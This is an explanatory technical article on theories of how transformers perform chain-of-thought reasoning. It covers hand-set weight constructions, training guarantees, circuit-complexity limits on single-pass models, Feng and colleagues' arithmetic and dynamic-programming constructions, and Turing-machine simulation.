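# Theories of how transformers perform chain-of-thought: what constructed models and trained models show

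## What it means to prove that a transformer can reason step by step

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It generates text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, adding each token to the text before producing the next. Transformers often solve harder problems if they write out intermediate steps and then read them back before answering. This is called chain-of-thought, or CoT.

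Theorists have tried to explain why step-by-step reasoning helps transformers, mostly in two ways. Some set a transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out a known procedure, which proves that such a transformer exists. Others start with a simplified transformer with random weights, train it on step-by-step data, and prove what weights it ends up with. The two kinds of proof are easy to confuse without some of the technical details.

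### Inside a transformer

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the vector for the token $w_i$ at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i),$$

where WE depends only on which token it is and PE only on where it stands. These vectors, the embeddings, then pass through a fixed number $L$ of layers, and each layer has two parts.

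Attention moves information between positions. Each position multiplies its vector by three matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Position $i$ then scores every position $j$ by how well its own query matches the key at $j$, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and takes the average of the values in those shares:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(s_{ij'})}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

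Here $d_{\mathrm{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors and $W_O$ is another matrix. The formula for $\alpha$ is the softmax, which turns scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, into shares of about 79%, 11% and 11%. Many proofs replace softmax with hard attention, an idealised version in which only the highest-scoring position or positions count. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions.

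The feed-forward part computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 y + b_1) + b_2$ at each position separately, where ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in, so earlier information remains unless a layer cancels it. Real models also rescale their vectors between these parts (layer normalisation). Theorists often leave that out, although Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can change what a transformer can compute quite drastically.

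After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. If $F(w)$ is the token that the model produces after the string $w$, then in CoT the model extends $w$ to $w\cdot F(w)$, runs on that longer string, and repeats this for a number of steps set in advance.

In-context learning (ICL) means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a model that receives "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 6 → ?" and answers 13 has picked up the rule "double it and add one". If the examples also contain the middle step (3 → 6 → 7) and the model writes 12 before 13, it's doing chain-of-thought (CoT) as well. *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) treats ICL as CoT with only one step.

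### Two forms of theorem

Write $\theta$ for the full list of a transformer's weights, meaning every entry of its matrices and vectors, and $M_\theta$ for the model with those weights. Let $f$ be the task. A construction is a proof that

$$\exists\,\theta \;\; \forall x: \quad M_\theta(x) = f(x).$$

A proof that a transformer can reason step by step shows that there are weights $\theta$ with which the model gives the right answer on every input, or on every input up to a stated length. The prover writes these weights down and checks that they work. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects the standard tricks for doing this, such as weights that add two numbers, fetch the value at a given position or compute a logical function.

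A training guarantee needs more ingredients. The prover has to fix how the weights start out, what the training data look like, and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves all the weights a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t), \qquad \Pr\big[\mathrm{err}(\theta_T) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

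From this initialisation, after $T$ updates on this loss, the error is at most $\varepsilon$, except with some small probability $\delta$.

Li and colleagues, for example, proved a theorem of this form. Every trainable weight starts as a tiny random number, and the loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the correct next step. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at each step. The number of worked examples needed per prompt grows as $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of those examples whose inputs share the query's pattern. The numbers of training samples and updates needed grow as $1/\alpha^2$. Halving $\alpha$ therefore doubles the examples needed per prompt and quadruples the training samples and updates.

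Their proof about training relies on a simplified model with one attention layer, no feed-forward part and a value matrix that stays fixed throughout. Constructions can use deeper and more realistic networks because nobody has to track how the weights change during training. But constructions don't explain why gradient-based training would find such weights, as Li and colleagues point out about the earlier ones.

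A claim that a transformer *cannot* do something means that for every $\theta$ there is an input on which the model fails. Testing particular weights cannot prove this, no matter how many are tried. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes the same point about the P versus NP problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network.

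### A miniature: running parity by hand

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A step-by-step computation keeps a state that starts at 0 and updates it with each bit in turn using XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the successive states are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last one is the answer.

A one-layer transformer can do this. The four bits go at positions 1 to 4, and an equals sign, which counts as state 0, goes at position 5. The model then writes the states one after another. At every step, the newest token is the latest state, and the bit the model needs next is always four positions back.

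Setting the weights goes as follows. Each vector has eleven numbers: one for the token's value (0 or 1), eight that mark its position with a single 1 among 0s, and two blank ones for scratch work. Choose the query and key matrices so that position $i$ gives a score of 10 to itself and to position $i-4$, and 0 to everything else. When the model computes the last state it is at position 8, where $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$ and the shares come out as

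$$\frac{22{,}026}{2 \times 22{,}026 + 6} \approx 0.4999$$

for each of the two relevant positions. The other six get less than 0.02% between them. Attention has now retrieved the last state and the next bit, and their average $a$ goes into a blank slot.

The feed-forward layer only needs to turn that average into the XOR. It has two hidden units and computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1).$$

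If both inputs are 0, then $a = 0$ and the result is 0. If exactly one is 1, then $a = \tfrac12$ and the result is 1. If both are 1, then $a = 1$ and the result is $2 - 2 = 0$. The stray shares shift these values by less than 0.001, so the model writes 1 whenever the result is above one half.

| Step | Last state | Bit retrieved | Sum | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (equals sign) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
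| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This completes the construction for four bits. Much of the work on CoT also retrieves what the next step needs and then updates, but with more complex versions of both steps. Yang and colleagues describe general versions, in which attention can look up the value at a given index and a feed-forward layer can compute any logical function of $m$ bits exactly.

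The miniature also has a weakness, because it is built for exactly four bits. A version for $n$ bits needs about $2n$ position markers in every vector. The score of 10 also has to rise with the length to keep the stray shares small, but it rises slowly, and 20 is enough for a million bits. Yang and colleagues ask that anyone giving a construction state how its size depends on the maximum length and how hard its weights are to compute. Without some limit on these, a prover could hide the answers in the weights, and transformers would appear to solve problems that no computer can solve.

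### What training would have to find

Now suppose the same small network starts from tiny random weights. All its attention scores are close to 0, so at position 8 the model spreads its attention almost evenly over eight tokens and retrieves roughly the fraction of them that are 1s. The four positions that write a state can attend to 5, 6, 7 and 8 tokens, which gives 26 scores in total. The hand-made solution raises only eight of these. Gradient descent has to find those eight while also training the feed-forward layer to compute XOR.

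XOR makes it difficult to prove that training works, because the last state and the next bit predict the next state only when taken together. With random bits, from the second step on, each alone matches the next state only half the time. A training guarantee has to show that the updates lead the model to combine the two, and how many updates that takes.

Training doesn't have to produce the hand-made weights either. A score of 20 works as well as 10, and two attention heads (copies of the attention step that run side by side) could each fetch one of the two items. A trained network might instead count the 1s. So high accuracy on parity is weak evidence that a trained model contains this particular circuit.

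The training data usually include the steps. For the miniature, one example would be the full string "1 0 1 1 = 1 1 0 1", with a loss on each of the four states after the equals sign. When the model predicts the third state, it receives the correct first and second states, even if it would have predicted them wrongly. This method, called teacher forcing, splits one long problem into many short ones and corrects each step separately. Li and colleagues do essentially the same thing. Each of their training prompts contains the correct first $k-1$ steps, for a randomly chosen $k$, and the label is step $k$.

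At test time the model continues from its own output, not from a teacher's correct steps. If it writes 0 for the second state of the miniature when the correct state is 1, its third and fourth states will also be wrong, even if it makes no further mistake. A proof about single steps therefore needs an extra argument to cover whole chains. The simplest argument adds up the chances of failure. If each step goes wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ when everything before it is correct, a chain of $T$ steps is entirely correct with probability at least $1 - T\varepsilon$. For 100 steps at a 1% error rate, that bound is zero and guarantees nothing, and if the errors are independent, only about 37% of chains are entirely correct. So it matters whether a theorem bounds the error under teacher forcing or the error when the model reads its own output. Li and colleagues bound the error in the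 model's own chain, averaged over its steps.

### What a single pass can compute

To prove that CoT lets a transformer do more, theorists need a limit on what it can do without CoT. They take this limit from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. In all the classes below, circuit size grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of $n$, but each gate takes at most two inputs. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. TC0 lies inside NC1, which lies inside P.

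Most results assume log-precision, meaning that each number inside the model has a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ for an input of $n$ tokens. For a million tokens, that is a small multiple of 20 bits. With a fixed number of bits, an attention share of $1/n$ eventually rounds to zero, so the model can no longer average over a long input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed-precision models stay within the smaller class AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates.

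A transformer with a fixed number of layers and log-precision that answers in one pass can only solve problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit this to Merrill and Sabharwal, Strobl, and Chiang, and the idea behind it is simple enough to sketch for a model whose vectors have a fixed length:

1. Whatever a position computes on its own involves a fixed number of log-precision numbers. A function of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can store the whole table of answers and look up the right row in constant depth.
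2. The only operation that mixes all $n$ positions is the sum inside attention. Majority gates can add up $n$ such numbers in constant depth.
3. The model has $L$ layers, and $L$ doesn't depend on $n$. Stacking $L$ circuits of constant depth gives another circuit of constant depth.

TC0 is an upper bound, and a given transformer may well fall short of it. Log-precision transformers reach essentially all of TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the input. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test (2026)* lists as a conjecture that they don't reach all of it if the vectors' length stays constant.

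Chain-of-thought (CoT) lets a transformer compute through more layers in sequence than a single pass allows. Each new token takes another full pass that depends on the tokens before it, so $T$ tokens give up to $T \times L$ layers in sequence. With only about $\log n$ intermediate tokens, there are only polynomially many chains the model could write, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel, and the model can still solve only problems in TC0. With polynomially many tokens, Kolaitis and Sengupta report, log-precision transformers with hard attention solve exactly the problems in P.

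The running parity in the miniature example is within the TC0 limit. A majority gate with some extra constant inputs can test whether at least $k$ of the bits are 1, and further gates can combine these tests to check whether the count is odd. The TC0 limit therefore gives no reason to think that parity needs intermediate steps, so any argument for writing them out has to come from training.

For harder problems, the argument assumes that the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are different, which almost all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Working out whether a bracketed logical formula is true is as hard as any problem in NC1, so under this assumption a one-pass transformer can't do it for all lengths. Bracketed arithmetic gives similar results. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) still listed the question of whether the classes differ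 as open on 10 November 2026. Theorists often begin by separating two classes in an artificial setting where the circuits can consult a made-up black box, but the paper notes that for TC0 and NC1 even this would be equivalent to solving the real problem.

No one has proved that TC0 differs from NC1, or even from P. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that only add and multiply. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. If TC0 equals NC1, the claims about what one-pass transformers cannot do with formulas would no longer be supported. The constructions that solve the same problems with CoT would still hold, because they don't assume that the two classes differ.

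## Evaluating arithmetic with weights set by hand

Bracketed arithmetic is a standard example of a task that separates one-pass transformers from transformers that write out their steps. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved both the limitation of the one-pass models and the ability of the models that write out their steps. Later theorists have often started from their construction.

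Their input is an expression with numbers, the four operations and brackets, followed by an equals sign. The numbers are integers modulo a prime $p$, so only the remainder after division by $p$ matters. With $p = 11$, for example, 2 × 7 is 3 and 3 − 5 is 9. There are only $p$ different numbers, so each can have its own token.

The negative half assumes that TC0 ≠ NC1. For any prime $p$, any number of layers $L$ and any polynomial $Q$, there is an input length $n$ at which every log-precision transformer with $L$ layers and width (the length of the model's vectors) at most $Q(n)$ gets some expression wrong if it has to answer directly. The limit on width matters because a wide enough network could gather the whole input at the last position and store the answer to every possible expression.

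The positive result needs no assumption about complexity classes. For every prime $p$ and every length $n$, there is a transformer with five layers and five attention heads per layer that writes out a correct solution to every expression up to length $n$. Its width depends on $p$ but not on $n$. Its weights grow at most polynomially with $n$, so log-precision is enough to store them. Feng and colleagues' construction for systems of linear equations needs only four layers.

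### Why a single pass falls short

The proof of the negative half turns logic into arithmetic. In 1987 Samuel Buss showed that evaluating Boolean formulas, such as (1 ∧ (0 ∨ 1)), is as hard as any problem in NC1. Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Feng and colleagues translate each formula into an arithmetic expression with the same value:

$$f(\neg\varphi) = 1 - f(\varphi), \qquad f(\varphi \wedge \psi) = f(\varphi) \times f(\psi), \qquad f(\varphi \vee \psi) = 1 - (1 - f(\varphi)) \times (1 - f(\psi)).$$

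The example becomes (1 × (1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 1))), which equals 1. Every subformula evaluates to 0 or 1, so the translation works for any prime.

A TC0 circuit can do the translation by replacing some symbols and inserting a few more next to the brackets around each "or". Finding those brackets requires counting, which majority gates can do in constant depth.

Suppose a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width could evaluate every expression in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a TC0 circuit can simulate such a transformer. Putting the translator in front of that circuit would give a constant-depth circuit for Boolean formulas. TC0 would then contain all of NC1, which contradicts the assumption. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the simulation result to precision far beyond practical use, so adding bits doesn't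 easily avoid the contradiction.

An ordinary computer evaluates an expression in time roughly proportional to its length. A transformer has difficulty because it must do the work in parallel, within a fixed number of layers, even though the operations depend on one another.

For linear equations, Feng and colleagues start from a different hard problem. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from state to state as it reads symbols. For some automata, deciding whether the machine ends in an accepting state is as hard as any problem in NC1. To express this problem as a linear system, they define a variable $x_{i,q}$ that equals 1 if the machine is in state $q$ after $i$ symbols and 0 otherwise. Each $x_{i,q}$ is the sum of $x_{i-1,r}$ over the states $r$ from which symbol $i$ leads to $q$. One last variable is the sum of the variables for the accepting states after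 the final symbol. They order the variables so that the transformer must output this sum first, so a model that could solve the system directly would solve the hard problem with its first token.

### The parts of the construction

To prove their positive result, Feng and colleagues first build a small set of operations out of attention and feed-forward layers, then use them like instructions in a program. Generating one token after another acts as the program's loop.

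Attention can do a conditional copy, in which a position fetches the content of the one earlier position that meets some condition. The trick is to give that position a score of 0 and every other position a score of −1 or less. To fetch from the position just before $i$, for example, set

$$q_i = \big((i-1)^2,\; i-1,\; 1\big), \qquad k_j = \big(-1,\; 2j,\; -j^2\big), \qquad q_i \cdot k_j = -(i - 1 - j)^2 .$$

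The score is 0 only when $j = i-1$. Multiplying all scores by a factor that grows like $\log n$ leaves the other positions with a negligible share of the attention after the softmax. If several positions meet the condition, an extra term in the score can favour the leftmost or the most recent.

Attention can also compute a conditional mean, which is the average over all positions that meet a condition. This lets the model count. For example, if each position holds a 1 when its token is an equals sign and a 0 otherwise, the average over the first $i$ positions, multiplied by $i$, is the number of equals signs so far.

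That multiplication takes place in the feed-forward layer, which uses GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU. Near zero, $\mathrm{GeLU}(x) + \mathrm{GeLU}(-x)$ is approximately a constant times $x^2$. Since

$$(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2 = 4ab,$$

four hidden units are enough to multiply two numbers. Scaling the inputs down first makes the approximation as accurate as the proof requires.

A feed-forward layer can also select between two vectors according to a flag. It adds a large number to one and subtracts it from the other, which pushes the unwanted vector below zero, so ReLU sets it to zero. The remaining operation is a lookup table, with one hidden unit for every combination of input tokens. Each unit activates only when all its tokens match, and then contributes the stored answer. A table over $k$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$ needs $V^k$ units.

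### A worked example

Feng and colleagues fix the format of the solution in advance. Each step carries out the leftmost operation that is ready and copies everything else. An operation is ready if it joins two neighbouring numbers and the usual rules of precedence allow it to go first. In 2 × 7 − 5, the subtraction isn't ready because a multiplication sign stands before the 7. Looking at the token on either side of the two numbers is always enough to decide whether an operation is ready, so a network of fixed size can do it. If the result is left alone in a pair of brackets, the step removes the brackets too.

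Modulo 11, the solution for the example is therefore

$$2 \times (3 + 4) - 5 \;=\; 2 \times 7 - 5 \;=\; 3 - 5 \;=\; 9 .$$

The first two layers compute an address for every token, which consists of the expression the token belongs to and its place in that expression. The closing equals sign takes the last place. Layer 1 counts the equals signs so far and finds the latest one, and layer 2 fetches the same information from one position back. In the original expression, the 4 is at place 6 and the minus sign is at place 8.

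Suppose the model has written $d$ tokens of a new expression. In layer 3, five attention heads fetch the tokens at places $d+1$ to $d+5$ of the previous expression. The feed-forward layer looks up these five tokens and the last written token in a table. The table determines whether a calculation happens here and, if so, gives the result and the number $r$ of tokens that the result replaces. If no calculation happens, the candidate for the next token is the one at place $d+1$.

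Layer 4 checks whether the model has already done a calculation in the current expression and fetches the corresponding $r$. Layer 5 then fetches the token at position $d + r$, and its feed-forward part selects between this token and the candidate from layer 3.

| Last token | $d$ | What attention fetches | What the feed-forward layers compute | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 0 | 2 × ( 3 + | Not ready, since a bracket follows ×; keep the first token | 2 |
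| 2 | 1 | × ( 3 + 4 | Last token is a number; keep the first token | × |
| × | 2 | ( 3 + 4 ) | 3 + 4 = 7, with $r = 5$ | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | place 3 + 5 = 8: − | Already calculated; select the copy | − |
| − | 4 | place 4 + 5 = 9: 5 | Select the copy | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | place 5 + 5 = 10: = | Select the copy | = |
| = | 0 | 2 × 7 − 5 | 2 × 7 = 14, which is 3, with $r = 3$ | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | place 1 + 3 = 4: − | Select the copy | − |
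| − | 2 | place 2 + 3 = 5: 5 | Select the copy | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | place 3 + 3 = 6: = | Select the copy | = |
| = | 0 | 3 − 5 = | 3 − 5 = −2, which is 9 | 9 |

After a calculation, the five heads of layer 3 still fetch tokens, but the tokens are misaligned. For example, when the last token is 7, they fetch "3 + 4 ) −". The final layer ignores these tokens because a calculation has already happened, which is also why the model does only one operation per step.

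The published proof needs two small fixes. Feng and colleagues describe $r$ as the amount by which the expression gets shorter, which would be 4 for "(3 + 4)", but the copying only lines up if $r$ is 5, the number of tokens replaced. The copying rule would also write another equals sign after the 9, so a complete version needs a rule for stopping once a single number remains.

Copying relies on attention. A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and keeps only a memory whose size stays the same as it reads. Feng and colleagues prove that such a network with log precision can't write solutions in the same format unless its memory grows at least in proportion to $n/\log n$, because the first step has to reproduce almost the whole expression and a smaller memory can't hold it.

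### Effective depth

Feng and colleagues explain the gap between the two halves with what they call effective depth, the number of layers the whole chain passes through in sequence. Each of the example's eleven tokens takes one pass through five layers, so the effective depth is up to 55.

This explanation does not cover how long the chain has to be. An expression with $k$ operators and no brackets needs $k^2 + k - 1$ written tokens in this format. With 100 operators, the chain has 10,099 tokens for 100 calculations, and nearly all of the tokens are copies.

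Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, prove that if each attention head looks at exactly one position, any chain that computes the parity of $N$ bits must grow at least in proportion to $N$. Their proof fixes some of the input bits to draw the attention heads to them, so that each token of the chain depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. If the chain is too short, some of the remaining bits can't influence the answer, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

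The sum of a string of bits modulo 2, such as 1 + 0 + 1 + 1, is their parity, so the bound suggests that chains for arithmetic must also grow at least linearly in such models. Chains in Feng and colleagues' format grow quadratically, well above this lower bound.

### Linear equations and dynamic programming

For linear equations, the written solution is Gaussian elimination, the usual school method of removing one variable at a time. Feng and colleagues give this example modulo 11:

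$$2x_1 + 3x_2 + 3x_3 = 8, \qquad x_1 + 7x_2 = 0, \qquad 2x_2 + x_3 = 1 .$$

The first step uses the first equation to remove $x_1$ from the others. The model computes the new coefficient of $x_3$ in the second equation from four old coefficients, as $0 - (3 \div 2) \times 1$. Modulo 11, $3 \div 2$ is 7, because $2 \times 7 = 14$ leaves 3. The new coefficient is therefore −7, which equals 4 modulo 11. The first three layers determine which equation to use and which token comes next, and the fourth fetches the coefficients and looks up the result. The solution is $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 10$.

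The same recipe extends to dynamic programming, which solves a problem by working through smaller ones in order and storing each answer for later. Edit distance is a typical case. It is the lowest cost of turning one string $u$ into another string $v$ by inserting letters (at cost $a$ each), deleting them ($b$) or replacing them ($c$). Let $D(j,k)$ be the cost for the first $j$ letters of $u$ and the first $k$ letters of $v$. Then

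$$D(j,k) = \min\big\{\, D(j,k-1) + a,\;\; D(j-1,k) + b,\;\; D(j-1,k-1) + c\,[u_j \ne v_k] \,\big\},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the letters differ and 0 if they match. Attention fetches three earlier answers and two letters, and the feed-forward layers compute the minimum.

Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with constant depth, width and number of heads can solve any dynamic programming problem that meets a few conditions by outputting the answer to each subproblem in turn. Each answer may depend on only a fixed number of input tokens and earlier answers. The number of answers may grow only polynomially with the length of the input. Small feed-forward networks must be able to approximate the update rule, the order of the subproblems and the rule for finding what each one needs. The model in this proof outputs each subproblem and its answer as a vector of numbers rather than as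 tokens from a vocabulary. Each vector is rounded to the nearest allowed value and fed back into the model.

One problem in this family is testing whether a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace a single symbol with other symbols, can generate a given string. If TC0 ≠ NC1, there is a context-free language for which no one-pass transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width gives the right answer on all strings. When the grammar is part of the input, the problem is as hard as any in P, and the construction with CoT still solves it. The computer scientist David Chiang pointed out that an early version of the paper misidentified which variant is that hard.

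A chain of thought of polynomial length can still be impractically long. The proof's version of the algorithm has one entry for every combination of six indices, and the model writes out every entry. For a string of 20 symbols and a grammar with 10 replaceable symbols and 30 rules, that is about 6 million entries.

### What trained models did

Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks, with a million training examples for each dataset and 100,000 test examples. In the two mathematical tasks, all numbers were integers modulo 11.

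| Task | Sizes | Steps in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4, 5 or 6 operators | The expression after each operation |
| Linear equations | 3, 4 or 5 variables | The system after each elimination |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 50, 80 or 100 numbers | The answers to the subproblems |
| Edit distance | Strings of 12, 16 or 20 letters on average | The answers to the subproblems |

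Some models saw the steps during training, and others saw only the problem and the final answer. Three layers were enough for models trained with the steps to reach nearly perfect accuracy on every task at every size. For five equations, the model had to write about 500 tokens without a mistake that spoiled the answer. Models trained without the steps had up to five layers and mostly stayed below 60%. They usually improved with depth but got much worse as the problems grew, and they did worst on linear equations.

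The models also remained accurate when trained on flawed data. In one test on expressions with ten operators, the researchers deleted 30% of the steps and replaced one token in 30% of those that remained. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 95.8%. They also trained a model on expressions with 1 to 15 operators and tested it on expressions with 16 to 18. It still did well, although 18 operators is only a fifth more than 15. For this test they used relative position encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, whereas the hand-made construction uses absolute positions.

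These trained models can't have learned the construction as the proof describes it. They had three layers, while the construction has five, and each of their feed-forward layers had 1,024 hidden units. The lookup table in the construction's third layer covers six tokens. The vocabulary has 18 tokens (eleven numbers, four operations, two brackets and the equals sign), so a table with a unit for every combination needs $18^6$ units, or about 34 million. A cleverer table could be much smaller. The experiments show that training can find some solution, but they didn't examine what the trained networks do internally, so they don't establish which one.

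### How far the argument reaches

The negative half depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, removed such an assumption for a different task. Their prompt lists $L$ functions, and the model has to apply them in turn, each to the result of the one before. They prove that a transformer with $L$ layers fails whenever

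$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the size of each head and $p$ the number of bits per number. A one-layer transformer that writes out each result succeeds with a tiny network. However, the bound only applies to enormous inputs. For one layer and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 2.4. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, puts $Hdp$ at 57,344 for an open model with 28 layers and calculates that the theorem would only start to apply to it at about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

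Feng and colleagues' negative theorem has a similar gap. It guarantees only that a direct-answer model gets at least one expression wrong at some unspecified length, so it can't explain why their trained models did badly on expressions with four to six operators.

Difficulty in training is a plausible alternative explanation. Amiri and colleagues point out that CoT also helps with parity and multiplication, which are in TC0. They cite Hahn and Rofin, who found that if a function changes when almost any input bit flips, a transformer can compute it only at very sharp minima of the loss. Gradient descent rarely finds such minima on long inputs, and writing out the steps makes them much less sharp. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the direct-answer model also learned only from the final answer, while the model with steps got a training signal from every token.

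Kurtulush found that three larger open models answered 14–40% of GSM8K questions (school word problems) correctly when they had room only for a short answer, and 74–94% with CoT. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, CoT added at most 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy without CoT also fell as problems needed more consecutive steps, while accuracy with CoT stayed about the same. Either a limit on what the weights can compute or a failure of training to find the right weights would produce this pattern.

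Feng and colleagues argue that working modulo a prime loses no generality. The negative half of their result does extend to ordinary integers, because translated Boolean formulas only produce 0 and 1. The positive half is harder to extend, because its calculations come from a table with a row for every combination of numbers, and there are infinitely many integers.

Real language models also split long numbers into tokens of a few digits. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied this setting in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. They constructed log-precision transformers of fixed depth and width that add long lists of integers without intermediate steps. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers takes a width proportional to $n^2$. If precision is limited to a fixed number of bits, both tasks need a model whose size grows faster than any polynomial. So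 a log-precision model can do the individual operations in one pass, and expressions are hard because of their nested brackets.

The weights in the positive half may also change with the input size $n$, although the network's depth and width stay fixed. A network built for length 100 handles shorter expressions too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it handles length 101. The success on 16 to 18 operators is therefore an observation about training that the theorem doesn't predict.

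The proof covers only the paper's step format, and it starts from weights that already produce that format. Feng and colleagues leave open why a prompt such as "let's think step by step" leads a model to write out its reasoning, how models generalise from step-by-step examples, and how they could learn from few examples or from final answers alone. In the experiments, the models that wrote out their steps had learned from large sets of step-by-step solutions, and no theorem in the paper shows that gradient descent had to succeed.

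## Running arbitrary programs with weights set by hand

Feng and colleagues built a separate transformer for each kind of problem. A more general approach is to build a transformer that simulates a computer, so that one method of setting the weights works for any task a program can solve.

Theorists usually choose the Turing machine as the computer for a model to imitate. It has a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned at one cell, and a fixed number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under its head and uses a fixed table to look up what to do for that symbol and its current state. The table gives the symbol to write, the state to enter and whether to move the head left or right. With enough time and tape, a Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can. A model that can imitate every Turing machine is called Turing complete.

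Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, proved that transformers are Turing complete. Their transformer uses hard attention, generates one output for each step of the Turing machine it simulates, and stores numbers with unlimited precision. They also showed that it is no longer Turing complete if each number has a fixed number of bits.

Position encodings are essential too. Without them, the output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in the input. Such a transformer can't compute the parity of the number of a's, because it gives the same answer for "ab" and "aabb".

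### One token per machine step

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, extended the result to log-precision transformers that read and write a single sequence, as current language models do. Their model writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction its tape head moves.

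The model never writes out the tape, so it has to work out the symbol under the head from the record of earlier steps:

1. Attention averages all the moves so far, counting a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1. At position $i$ of the text this gives $h/i$, where $h$ is the cell the head is on.
2. Attention then finds the latest token that wrote to cell $h$ and retrieves the symbol it wrote. If there is no such token, the cell still holds its original symbol.
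3. The feed-forward layer looks up the symbol and the state in the machine's table, and the result is the next token.

For example, a machine can add 1 to a binary number written with its lowest bit first. Given 3, written 1 1 0, it should produce 4, written 0 0 1. The machine turns 1s into 0s until it finds a 0, turns that into a 1, and goes back to the start.

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Where the model finds it | Token written |
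|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Input | Write 0, go right, keep carrying |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Input | Write 0, go right, keep carrying |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Input | Write 1, go left, start returning |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Token from step 2 | Write 0, go left, keep returning |

Before step 4, the head has moved +1, +1 and −1, so it is one cell to the right of where it started. The input has a 1 in that cell, but the token from step 2 replaced it with a 0. In the published proof, the input is on a separate read-only tape, and the machine writes on other tapes.

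### The layer-norm hash

In step 2, the model must check whether two cell numbers are equal. Plain numbers don't work as queries and keys, because a query of 3 scores higher with a key of 100 than with a key of 3. The cell numbers are also fractions such as $h/i$, with a different denominator at each position.

Merrill and Sabharwal solve both problems by storing the number $u$ as a vector of length 1, which they call the layer-norm hash:

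$$\phi(u) = \frac{(u,\; 1,\; -u,\; -1)}{\sqrt{2(u^2+1)}}, \qquad \phi(u)\cdot\phi(v) = \frac{uv+1}{\sqrt{(u^2+1)(v^2+1)}} .$$

The product equals 1 if $u = v$ and is smaller otherwise. Layer normalisation, which transformers already have, does the scaling. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by the vector's length. The negative copies make the average zero, so only the division changes the vector. If the model starts from $(h/i,\, 1/i,\, -h/i,\, -1/i)$, the division also removes the factor $1/i$, and the result is $\phi(h)$ at every position.

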